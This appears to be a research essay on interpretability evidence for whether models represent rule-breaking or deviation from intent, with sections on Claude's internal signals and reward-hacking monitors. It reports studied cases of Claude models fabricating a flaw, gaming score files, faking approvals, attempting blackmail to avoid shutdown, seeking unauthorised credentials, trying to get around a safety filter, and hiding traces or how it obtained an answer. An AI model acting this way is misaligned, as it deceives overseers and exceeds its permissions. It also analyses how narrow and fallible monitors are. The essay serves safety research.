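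But an upcoming verdict can't explain everything. Liga and colleagues removed the attention heads that move moral judgments and gave 14 models 400 one-sentence scenarios from an existing moral benchmark. This shrank the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when they removed random heads. The heads also mattered when the prompt was only a phrase followed by "is", with no request for a judgment. But when the models had to choose between options labelled A and B, removing the heads had a larger effect than every random removal in only about half of the models. The heads may therefore matter most when a model is about to use evaluative words.

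Liga and colleagues also computed a direction from cases about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Adding it raised the models' moral judgments too, and their judgments of things such as a harvest after a drought. This happened in all 14 models, which makes it the best evidence here for a general good-or-bad signal.

### No common feature for broken grammar

If a model represented bad grammar mainly as a kind of badness, some sparse autoencoder feature should respond to every type of grammatical mistake. Hardy and Padó, whose study came out in May 2026, found no such feature. (The code error feature in Claude was inactive on English typos, which also counts against a feature for everything bad.)

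They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, and ranked each feature $j$ by how much more active it was on the ungrammatical ones:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z^{\text{bad}}_{i,t,j} - z^{\text{good}}_{i,t,j}\right).$$

Here $z_{i,t,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$ in pair $i$. They switched off the highest-ranked features one layer at a time and compared the effect with switching off random ones. Depending on the model, their first criterion (ungrammatical sentences become more likely) held for 6 to 13 of the 13 grammatical phenomena, before any check for statistical significance. Their second criterion (the log-probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05) held for only 1 to 6. Switching off just the top feature didn't help much, so switching off too many at once was not the whole problem.

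The third criterion requires a larger effect on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, but its formula seems stricter than that. In GPT-2, switching off the features for agreement between determiners and nouns raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and of grammatical ones by only 0.046. This still failed the third criterion because the formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the change, rather than how much each probability changed. A model that still assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence fails, however selective the effect was. Correcting the formula would let more candidates pass the third criterion, but most candidates would still fail the second.

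Hardy and Padó suggest they might have missed a real violation feature because their score selected the wrong features, the autoencoders absorbed the right ones into others, or the models spread the information over several layers. Their result counts against the simplest badness explanation, in which anything bad activates the same feature. It is compatible with the grammar direction in *Value Entanglement*, since a direction can be the sum of many features that each respond to a different mistake.

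### Different kinds of moral wrong

The representations of different moral wrongs overlap only partly. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to separate 32 moral sentences from matched neutral ones in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26. For six non-moral concepts, including sentiment and grammaticality, the average was 0.013.

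So the moral concerns share a component that these other concepts don't share with one another. That component might not be specifically moral, because sentences about cruelty or loyalty are also emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the control that would separate moral content from emotional content.

The study also shows that a shared direction can easily come from the choice of neutral text. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all six non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral sentences, instead of giving each example its own neutral match, the average cosine rose to 0.53 because every direction then included the difference from that one neutral set. Subtracting the same collection of ordinary text from bugs, hacks and broken promises would probably create a similar shared direction.

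The moral directions also ranked texts well in a different style of writing. Reblitz-Richardson moved the probes from plain statements to short narratives about moral dilemmas, and for every concern the direction scored the moral text above its neutral match more than 95% of the time. But as yes-or-no classifiers, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. This can happen when narratives score higher overall than statements. Suppose neutral statements score 2, moral ones score 4, and the cut-off is 3. If neutral narratives score 5 and moral ones 7, the ranking is still perfect, but the classifier labels every narrative as moral.

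This bears on a stronger claim in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026), that the uneven transfer of probes between kinds of moral question rules out a single good-or-bad dimension. Xu and colleagues trained probes on five parts of a moral benchmark and tested each one on the others. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on questions of duty was 67% accurate on questions of character, while one trained on everyday moral intuitions was only 51% accurate on questions of justice.

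I don't think it does. Their figures are accuracies, so a shifted cut-off could produce a result near 50% even if the direction still ranked the answers well. Their later checks also weaken the result. The probes often changed their predictions when the researchers paraphrased a question, and steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model picked A or B without improving its moral judgments. The probes may have learned the templates of the five parts as much as their moral content.

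### How both can be true

General overlap and separate representations are compatible. Suppose each moral concern $i$ has a direction made of a shared part $s$ and a part of its own $u_i$, where all these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other:

$$d_i = \sqrt{c}\,s + \sqrt{1-c}\,u_i.$$

The cosine between any two of these directions is exactly $c$. With Reblitz-Richardson's value of 0.26, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared, and the rest is specific to that direction.

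This geometry also produces partial transfer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a violation of one concern shifts activations by 4 units along its own direction, and that noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A shift of $\delta$ gives an AUROC of $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the concern's own probe scores 0.998. Along another concern's direction, the shift is only $0.26 \times 4 = 1.04$, so that concern's probe scores 0.77. Researchers could cite this score as evidence of a common representation because it is above chance, or as evidence of separate ones because it is well below 0.998.

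Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads that evaluate every kind of conduct also write information about which standard applies. A classifier could identify the standard from the heads' output 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Yet this information had little effect on the verdict. Removing the direction for moral words lowered moral preferences by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. A model could represent deviation from intent in the same way, so that a probe can read it but the model's verdict depends mostly on a general evaluation.

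### Good for a goal without being good

Some of what a model represents as good is unrelated to morality or quality. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, built a direction in Qwen3-8B from a guessing game. In the game, an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a secret rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies with +1 or −1. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, the researchers take its next paragraph and subtract the average activation before the dash from the average after it.

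A dash is not good in general, but the user wants one in this game. On 25 new rules, the direction separated text after the required element from text before it with an AUROC above 0.95. However, text after the element always comes later in the paragraph, and this difference in position may have contributed to the separation.

This direction comes closer to deviation from intent than a moral direction does. It also responds to code, with lower scores for programs with bugs than for correct ones. But replacing the variable names with single letters, which doesn't change what a program does, lowered the scores more clearly than adding a logical bug. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. Steering it downwards made Qwen change course more often on maths problems.

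The goal also doesn't have to be the user's. After models were trained to prefer a particular word, they assigned it the highest value among several options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. A model that predicts its rigging of tests will succeed might also score high on this direction, just as the signal for a task going badly fell once Qwen had hacked the tests. Being off track is therefore a separate rival explanation that a control for badness alone wouldn't exclude.

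### A cruel letter that the user wanted

Suppose a user asks for a cruel anonymous letter to a neighbour, and the assistant writes it. The letter is harmful, but it is exactly what the user wanted. Another user asks for a complaint about a neighbour's noise, and the assistant ignores the request and writes a warm thank-you card. The cruel letter should score higher than the card on a direction for badness, but lower on a direction for deviation from intent.

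These two cases also differ in topic and wording, so a proper experiment would use the same two letters after each of two requests.

| Request | Letter written | Score if the signal is badness | Score if the signal is deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | Cruel | high | low |
| Cruel | Kind | low | high |
| Kind | Kind | low | low |
| Kind | Cruel | high | high |

Let $r$ be +1 for a cruel request and −1 for a kind one, and let $o$ be +1 for a cruel letter and −1 for a kind one. The experimenter can then fit the scores with

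$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta_r r + \beta_o o + \gamma\,ro.$$

A signal for the letter's badness makes $\beta_o$ positive and leaves $\gamma$ at zero. A signal for deviation makes $\gamma$ negative, because $ro$ is −1 exactly when the letter doesn't match the request. A direction that mixes the two would show both effects, and their sizes would indicate how much of each it contains. (Surprise would also make $\gamma$ negative, so the experiment still needs a comparison with token probabilities.)

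Cruelty is an imperfect test because the model's developer probably doesn't want it to write cruel letters for anyone, so a letter that satisfies the user would deviate from what the developer wanted. Grammar and price avoid this conflict. A teacher may need a sentence with a mistake in it, and a film crew may need a cheap watch for a character who is short of money. If $\gamma$ is negative for all three, general badness is a poor explanation.

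The shared signal could still be only "bad", because a reply that ignores a request is also a bad reply. A general evaluation that covers every standard could include "did as asked". To check this, the experimenter could build a badness direction from events in which nobody asked for anything, such as Liga and colleagues' pairs about winning or losing a raffle. If $\gamma$ stays negative after the experimenter removes that direction, the model has some representation of the mismatch beyond general badness. One removal may not be enough, given the signs of redundant storage in *Value Entanglement*, so the experimenter should repeat it until a new probe can no longer distinguish good luck from bad.

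*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) shows that a crossed design can separate two related concepts. Its moral questions varied independently in two ways: whether they appealed to a rule or to consequences, and whether the correct verdict was to permit or to forbid. In three models, one direction correlated with the type of appeal and another with the verdict, both at 0.85 or higher, and each was only weakly related to the other factor.

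But the probe for question type, which was perfect on the benchmark, was only 59.4% accurate on 32 new examples that Shi wrote by hand. A simple keyword list scored 75%. A deviation probe should therefore also be tested on requests and letters in entirely new wording, and should have to beat a keyword list.

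## What Claude's activations show when it breaks rules

Anthropic has used the same few tools to study several kinds of failure in closely related Claude models, so its results are easier to compare than results from unrelated models. However, most of these results come from individual transcripts, and only some are quantified.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, covers the widest range of failures. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, next or later in the text.

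A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the last layer's activation by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens, an older method than the J-lens, applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. This often produces nonsense because earlier layers store information in a different form. The J-lens adds a step that translates their activations into the form $W_U$ is suited to.

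To find the translation, the researchers work out how a small change to an early activation would affect the last layer. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Changing it slightly alters the final activation at that token and at every later token $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that records how much each entry of the final activation changes for a small change in each entry of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over tokens and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

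$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

A Jacobian from a single passage would mix what a concept generally disposes the model to say with how that passage happens to use it. Averaging keeps the general part. To read a new activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual final steps:

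$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and $W_U$ scores "the" by the first entry and "spider" by the second. The logit lens then ranks "the" first. If the later layers on average swap the two entries, $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (1, 3), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

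The independent explainer *J-Space* (2026) shows this difference in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens listed "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens listed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24.

The listed words can also affect the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the web-spinning animal has, swapping the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 questions. The lens works best in the middle layers, because its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model and mostly predict the next token in the last few layers.

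### Different words for different failures

The table below gives some of the lens's readings and adds whose intent, if anyone's, the model had gone against at that point.

| What Claude was doing | Words in the lens | Whose intent had it gone against? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code with a bug that nobody had pointed out | "ERROR" | Nobody's. Whoever wrote the code had made the mistake. |
| Reading planted search results | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | Nobody's. The results were someone else's deception. |
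| Editing a score file instead of improving the system it measured | "manipulation", "realistic" | The person who wanted a better system |
| Inventing a security flaw after failing to find one | "panic", "fake" | The person who wanted a real one |
| Passing off a subagent's approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | Whoever was supposed to give approval |
| Starting an ordinary coding answer after training that taught it to cheat | "secretly", "deliberately", "fake" | Nobody's yet |
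| Thinking of something it was told not to think of | "damn", "fail" | The user |
| Continuing an answer that chose the option it liked less | "BUT" | Only its own preference |
| Playing a character, as instructed | "disclaimer", "fictional" | Nobody's |

The words appeared when Claude was deciding to break the rules or was breaking them. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a flaw in an operating system's code, and when it couldn't find one, it decided to add one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where Claude changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before Claude had written anything about deception. In the score file case, "manipulation" appeared while Claude typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided to make the edit.

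The right-hand column makes it hard to read these words as signs of a single representation of deviation. Some appeared when Claude was reading about someone else's failure, others before any failure had happened, and others when Claude was doing what it had been told. For example, "disclaimer" and "fictional" appeared when Claude played a character that the developer had asked for in the system prompt, so they seem to mark a departure from Claude's usual character rather than from the request.

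"Fake" recurs more than any other word in the table, but its meaning varies. It also appeared when Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake" and "fictional", blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Here "fake" probably represented the recognition that the scenario was a test, because removing an intention to deceive should have made misconduct less common.

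Even a word that sounds like an admission can come from the prompt. In another audit of Opus 4.6, a tool returned a wrong value, and Claude replaced it with the right one without telling the user. The lens listed "hiding" before the tool returned the value, when Claude had nothing yet to hide, and "secret" just after the wrong value appeared. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

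### Readings with a control group

"Secretly" and "deliberately" come from the reward-hacking model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained, which also behaved badly outside its training tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the J-lens research, describes this model as one whose training led it to write subtly sabotaged code. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of the model on 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which included a test to pass. They made each answer begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten.

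The version without the harmful training had almost none of these words. The other versions had many, including on a harmless request for a function to check credit card numbers. But the words were already common in a version that had been trained only on documents describing reward hacks and hadn't practised hacking. Practice increased the signal, and later safety training partly reduced it. The signal could therefore represent an intention to cheat, or an association between "I", code and cheating that the model learned from the documents. It can't represent a violation in the answer, because the answer had barely begun.

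The "damn" experiment is closer to an intent flip. Claude copied a sentence under instructions to think, or not to think, about something unrelated, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 40 such subjects, the subject reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial under either instruction, but the words about failure did not.

| Word in the top five | Told to think of it | Told not to: base model | Told not to: finished Claude model |
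|---|---|---|---|
| "damn" | 0% | 30% | 82% |
| Words starting with "fail" | 0% | 17% | 93% |

Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, so the text was the same under either instruction. Neither surprise at the text nor an error in it can therefore explain the difference. The thought was present under both instructions, but "damn" appeared only when the user didn't want the thought there.

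The experiment still covers only half of the crossed design, because Claude suppressed the thought too rarely to compare successes with failures. The prohibition itself might bring "damn" and "fail" to mind. Gurnee and colleagues accept this possibility and call their interpretation tentative. They also found that telling Claude the subject is irrelevant suppresses the thought better than forbidding it, so an experimenter could use that wording to obtain some successes. If the failure words appeared just as often in those, the instruction would be causing them rather than the failure.

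In the "BUT" experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly right after that opening, and much less after openings that contained a factual error or a choice that made no sense for a third person. Those openings should also have been surprising, so surprise alone doesn't explain the difference. Claude went on to argue for the option it had rejected in 88% of cases, but defended the incorrect openings only 3% of the time.

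The lens also listed "false", "despite" and "although" after all three kinds of unwanted opening, in both the base model and the finished one. This is slight evidence that factual error and conflict with a preference have something in common. However, writers also use these words to correct a statement, so the cases may share only the likelihood that a correction will follow.

### Several concepts, or one without a word?

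The simplest reading of the list is that Claude has several representations, perhaps one for faults in code, another for falsehood and another for failing at an instruction. But the lens isn't well suited to finding a more general one. It has one direction per token, so a concept that takes a whole phrase to express has no direction of its own. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two entries, and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues also think an abstract concept could be spread over many words, making it hard to recognise even if the model represents it along a single direction.

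That objection is limited because English has several short words for something going wrong, including "wrong" itself, and we might expect a general representation to make Claude more likely to say one of them. No such word recurs across the readings that Gurnee and colleagues describe. But they picked out the words that seemed informative, so they might have left out a dull word that appeared everywhere.

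A larger problem is that the lens misses much of what Claude computes. At any point in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's directions are typically active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The rest can still affect behaviour. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage with a French sentence inserted. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions, Claude named the wrong language but still noticed the inserted sentence. If Claude can detect a change of language without using these directions, it might also detect a mismatch between a request and an answer without them.

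Two other methods can describe activations in phrases. One is an "oracle lens" that Gurnee and colleagues trained for Claude Haiku 4.5, which turns an activation into a short list of phrases. On buggy code, its list included "delete keys while iterating" and the start of the error message that Python would give. These phrases describe the bug much better than "ERROR" does. The list also fits the more mundane interpretation of the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, that the feature predicts an error message.

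Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first copy describes an activation $h$ in ordinary prose $z$. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, giving $R(z)$, and training reduces the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

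A good description therefore has to contain the information the second copy needs to recover the activation. The descriptions can express relationships that a list of words can't, but they also contain invented details. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty may name a king who isn't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

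In one small reward hack, Opus 4.6 read a reward function that rewards even numbers, then answered 42 when the user asked for a random odd number. Gurnee and colleagues had an automated investigator assess three claims about what the model represented at the time. The investigator scored 10.0 out of 10 with prose descriptions and 4.5 with the lens, which gave it words such as "reward" and "rejection". The comparison is biased towards the descriptions, because the accepted answers came from them and the investigator saw only one layer of the lens. Still, the word "reward" alone doesn't show whether Claude represented its answer as something the user didn't want.

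### Features for transgression, concealment and guilt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, examines more serious violations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated process wrote pairs of texts with and without concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, then used the pairs to find the matching features. The researchers also added features they had noticed while reading transcripts.

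The researchers then used the features to search transcripts from the model's training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activity was in the top 1% of a comparison set, and a Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and read the most worrying of the rest. All these results come from early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes the final version commits the most destructive of these violations much less often.

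In one transcript, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug in the training setup left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic calls the missing tool an implied restriction, but nobody had intended one, and the model's solution was valid. If the feature represents a violation at all, it represents breaking a rule that the model had apparently inferred by mistake. The label may also be misleading, as it was for the moral features that Liga and colleagues first picked out.

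In a second transcript, a user wanted a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it and searched for others it wasn't authorised to use. Features for security risks and "unsafe and risky code" were active, as were features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback. Anthropic found evidence that the model represented the search as unsafe or as crossing a boundary, but no clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong. The same features might also activate on text about a security engineer doing the same work with full permission.

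In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a setting that would remove a safeguard. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a way around it. The filter blocked the second attempt too, and the model left the setting out. While the model wrote the plan, features for policy violation, evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned none of these. But the prose descriptions of its activations presented the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

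Concealment features were active in two rarer cases. In one, the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and removed the traces. In the other, its instructions prohibited it from looking at certain records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, but once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the answer without admitting how it had got it, and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

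The last transcript allows a useful comparison because the model broke the same instruction twice, first by accident and then knowingly. The features responded only after the model had information that the instruction was meant to keep from it. That fits a representation of cheating, but it also fits a general representation of deviation, since the model couldn't have represented the breach before the results came back. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a similar transcript in which the model sees the answer by accident and reports it immediately.

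Activations related to strategic manipulation appeared again when the model removed the traces of its new permissions and when it searched for files about how a task would be graded. The overlap is therefore clearest among acts that involve concealment or gaming. The recurrence of "fake" in the lens fits this pattern. So do the directions from rigged tests that affected lying in Qwen and their associated lens words, such as "trick", but none of this evidence extends to honest mistakes.

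### What steering did

For the steering experiments, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the act and let the model continue, with and without steering.

The directions that Anthropic reports as having reliable effects represent emotions and character traits rather than violations. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made destructive acts more common, and steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution or perfectionism made them less common. Anthropic suggests that the positive emotion directions push the model to act straight away, while the others make it stop and think. These results are roughly the reverse of what Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found in Qwen, where a direction for a task going badly increased cheating.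 The findings may differ because cheating and reckless deletion have different causes.

Steering with the transgression features gave a stranger result. In the missing-credentials case, turning the "unsafe and risky code" feature down made the model stick to ordinary methods. Turning it up also reduced the search for credentials, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, turning such a feature up by a moderate amount increased the violation, and turning it up further reduced it.

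Anthropic calls this a "dual role". On its account, such a feature represents both the content of the act and a negative judgment of it. A little more activity brings the act to mind and makes it more likely, while a lot more triggers a refusal. We can write this as a simple model. If $c(s)$ is the chance that the model considers the act at steering strength $s$, and $r(s)$ is the chance that it refuses after considering it, then

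$$P(\text{act}) = c(s)\,\big(1 - r(s)\big).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that turning the feature down gives $c = 0.1$ and $r = 0$, leaving it alone gives 0.6 and 0.1, and turning it up gives 0.9 and 0.8. The chance of a violation is then 10%, 54% and 18%. Both $c$ and $r$ rise with the feature, but a violation is most likely when the feature is left alone.

Some independent evidence supports the negative judgment. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But their cosine similarities with the feature were only about 0.13, so it is far from being a direction for disgust. A feature for danger could also produce refusals without representing that anyone had forbidden the act, because Claude is trained to refuse dangerous requests.

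### Recognising a violation and being about to commit one

A feature that is active during a violation could represent the risky subject matter, recognition that a rule is being broken, or a disposition to break it. These interpretations predict different results when the same act appears in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Risky subject matter | Recognition | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
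| Claude reads a record of someone else's unauthorised act | high | high | low |
| Claude knowingly plans the same act without permission | high | high | high |
| Claude plans the same act with permission | high | low | low |

Almost all the published examples from Mythos Preview belong in the middle row, where the three explanations agree. The search results give a hint about the top row. The researchers had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active because the model was only reading about the concept, so at least some of these features aren't pure dispositions. The policy-violation feature also became active both when the model first tried to add the forbidden setting and when it accepted that the filter was right to stop it. Recognition explains the second activation more naturally than a disposition does.

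The effect of turning a feature up suggests that it reflects a mixture of disposition and recognition. A pure disposition should make the act more common at any strength that leaves the model coherent, while pure recognition gives no obvious reason for a small increase to encourage it. Even when a model recognizes something about an act, it may represent the act as dangerous but not as forbidden, or represent a rule but not what the person behind the rule wanted. The card doesn't distinguish these possibilities because it contains no example of the same act with permission.

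Similarly, the word "fake" in the lens output doesn't alone show who is doing the faking, because it appears both when Claude reads planted search results and when it invents a flaw itself. In the model trained to hack, the deception words were strongest at "I" and weaker over the first 20 tokens of its own answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity. A simple test would be to compare the result with an answer that starts with "He" or "The programmer".

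One training experiment shows that such representations can affect behavior in more than one setting. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work to ask about its principles, then tested it without interruptions. On transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the model's dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In role-plays where the system prompt told it to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the lens directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the scores to 0.22 and 0.23, respectively. The directions therefore account for part of the improvement in both settings, but both settings test honesty, and the words express a principle rather than a breach of one. In the role-plays, being more honest with the user also meant disobeying the system prompt.

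### How Claude's activations score on the five tests

Auditors chose nearly all of these examples because they were interesting, so the examples aren't a random sample of Claude's violations. The search through training transcripts selected examples by the features' activity, which guaranteed that a feature would be active in the examples it found. To judge these features as detectors, we would need to know how often they are active when Claude follows the rules and how often they are inactive when it breaks one. The experiments on thought suppression, preferences and the model trained to hack avoid this problem because the researchers fixed the prompts in advance.

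| Test | Result for Claude | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading within one domain | Partly passed | Deception words separate the models exposed to reward hacks from an unmodified one on 40 coding prompts. For most other violations there are only single transcripts. |
| Transfer | Mixed | "Fake" and features for strategic manipulation recur across several deceptive acts. Bugs, failed suppression and conflicts with a preference have other words, and no one has scored a single fixed detector on all of them. |
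| Intent flip | Partly passed | "Damn" appears only when the user doesn't want the thought, with the copied text unchanged. It could be a response to the prohibition itself. |
| Steering | Partial | A feature for unsafe code can reduce a violation when researchers turn it either up or down. Emotion directions also change how often Claude breaks rules. |
| Rivals | Mostly open | Surprise doesn't explain "damn" or "BUT". Deception, danger and risky subject matter could explain most of the features. |

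## Using these signals to detect misbehaviour

Most of what a deployed model does is harmless, so a monitor needs a low false-alarm rate. A general signal for deviation from intent could catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen, but it would also respond to honest mistakes, which are probably much more common.

### What a general alarm would mostly find

All the numbers in this example are invented. A coding assistant completes 100,000 tasks, of which 5,000 contain honest bugs, 100 contain reward hacks and 94,900 are clean. A general detector catches 95% of the bugs and 95% of the hacks, and wrongly flags 1% of the clean tasks. It therefore flags 4,750 bugs, 95 hacks and 949 clean tasks, and the share of its flags that are hacks is

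$$\frac{95}{95 + 4750 + 949} \approx 1.6\%.$$

Someone looking for hacks would have to read about 61 flagged tasks to find each one.

The detector works very well for a developer who wants working code, since 84% of its flags are real faults. But someone who wants to know whether the model is misaligned has to separate the hacks from the bugs, and the detector's score doesn't help with that. A narrow detector that had the same error rates but treated bugs like clean tasks would flag 95 hacks and 999 other tasks, so 8.7% of its flags would be hacks. A more general signal can therefore be worse for detecting misalignment even when it makes no more errors.

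A second signal could help if it responded only when the model represented its own action as breaking a rule. Suppose that this signal responds to 80% of hacks, 2% of honest bugs and 2% of clean tasks, and that these rates are the same whether or not the general detector has flagged the task.

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Bugs flagged | Clean tasks flagged | Share of flags that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
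| General | 95 | 4,750 | 949 | 1.6% |
| Narrow | 95 | 50 | 949 | 8.7% |
| Knowing violation alone | 80 | 100 | 1,898 | 3.8% |
| General and knowing violation together | 76 | 95 | 19 | 40% |

The combination does far better than either signal alone, but it misses 24 hacks instead of 5. So a general signal could still be valuable as a first filter.

The 40% depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If half of the clean tasks that the general detector wrongly flags also trigger the second signal, the share falls to 12%. If the second signal instead responds to 20% of the bugs, perhaps because the model has partly detected them, the share falls to 7%.

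### Monitors built for reward hacking

Existing monitors for reward hacking can be very accurate on the kind of hack they were trained on but much less accurate on other kinds.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that updates its estimate of reward hacking as the model writes. They fine-tuned two versions each of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary instructions and one on *School of Reward Hacks*, the gameable requests that Meek and colleagues also used. They used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations of the last four layers into features, then trained linear classifiers on these to distinguish the hack-trained version from the ordinary one. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags an answer if the average reaches 0.5.

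The researchers tested the monitor on versions trained with 5% to 90% hacks, all new to the monitor, and compared its flags with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. The F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. Qwen's fully hack-trained version scored only 0.78, lower than any of the Qwen mixtures, even though the monitor's training data came from that version.

The labels may be the reason. Everything the hack-trained version wrote was labelled as hacking, including any honest answers, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the fine-tuned model instead of the hack. (The detector in the text-game experiment by two of the same researchers had the same problem.) All the hacks also came from one collection, so the scores don't show how well the monitor would detect other kinds.

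*HackTrace* labels each run by its behaviour rather than by the model that produced it. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve each programming problem, and GPT-5.4 checked most of the runs for rigged tests, hard-coded outputs and similar shortcuts. The best monitor combined activations with simple features of the finished files and ranked hacks above honest runs on the same problem with an AUROC of 0.997. It added about 8 milliseconds of computation.

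Activations alone reached 0.987 and file features alone reached 0.985, so a monitor gains only a little from activations on these hacks. Activations help most when the model can't edit the tests (0.997, compared with 0.973 for file features), probably because an edited test file is easy to spot without them.

Activations may also partly reflect the wording of the code. In one set of hacks, 93% of the solutions had a comment naming the shortcut. But a classifier based on Jacobian lens readings scored 0.969 on solutions without words such as "hardcode" and "expected".

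The low false-alarm rate is the most useful result for the base-rate problem. Under a neutral prompt with protected tests, only 37 of 4,000 runs contained a shortcut. With a threshold fixed in advance, the main activation-based detector flagged 73% of those 37 and about 0.1% of the honest runs, or roughly 27 correct flags and 4 false alarms. Only 28% of the 4,000 runs passed the visible tests, so most of the honest runs contained code that didn't work. The detector flagged almost none of these, although a perfect detector of deviation from intent would have flagged them all.

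### Shortcuts that the prompt allowed

Qwen rarely cheated on protected tests unless the prompt encouraged it, so the prompts used to generate the training data told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". The prompt for protected tests added that a program which recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs would count as success. The prompt therefore explicitly allowed hard-coding. *HackTrace* still labels hard-coding as a shortcut, because it defines shortcuts as departures from the designer's aim, which was a general solution.

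The detectors still worked when the researchers removed the permission, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. They respond to shortcuts whether or not the prompt allows them, roughly as a detector that failed the intent-flip test would. But the labels didn't depend on permission, so training didn't reward the detectors for using it, and the results don't show that Qwen lacks a representation of permission.

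### How narrow the monitors are

To see how well the main detector handles unfamiliar hacks, the researchers removed one kind at a time from its training data.

| Kind of hack left out of training | AUROC on that kind | AUROC with it included |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding the expected outputs | 0.992 | 0.996 |
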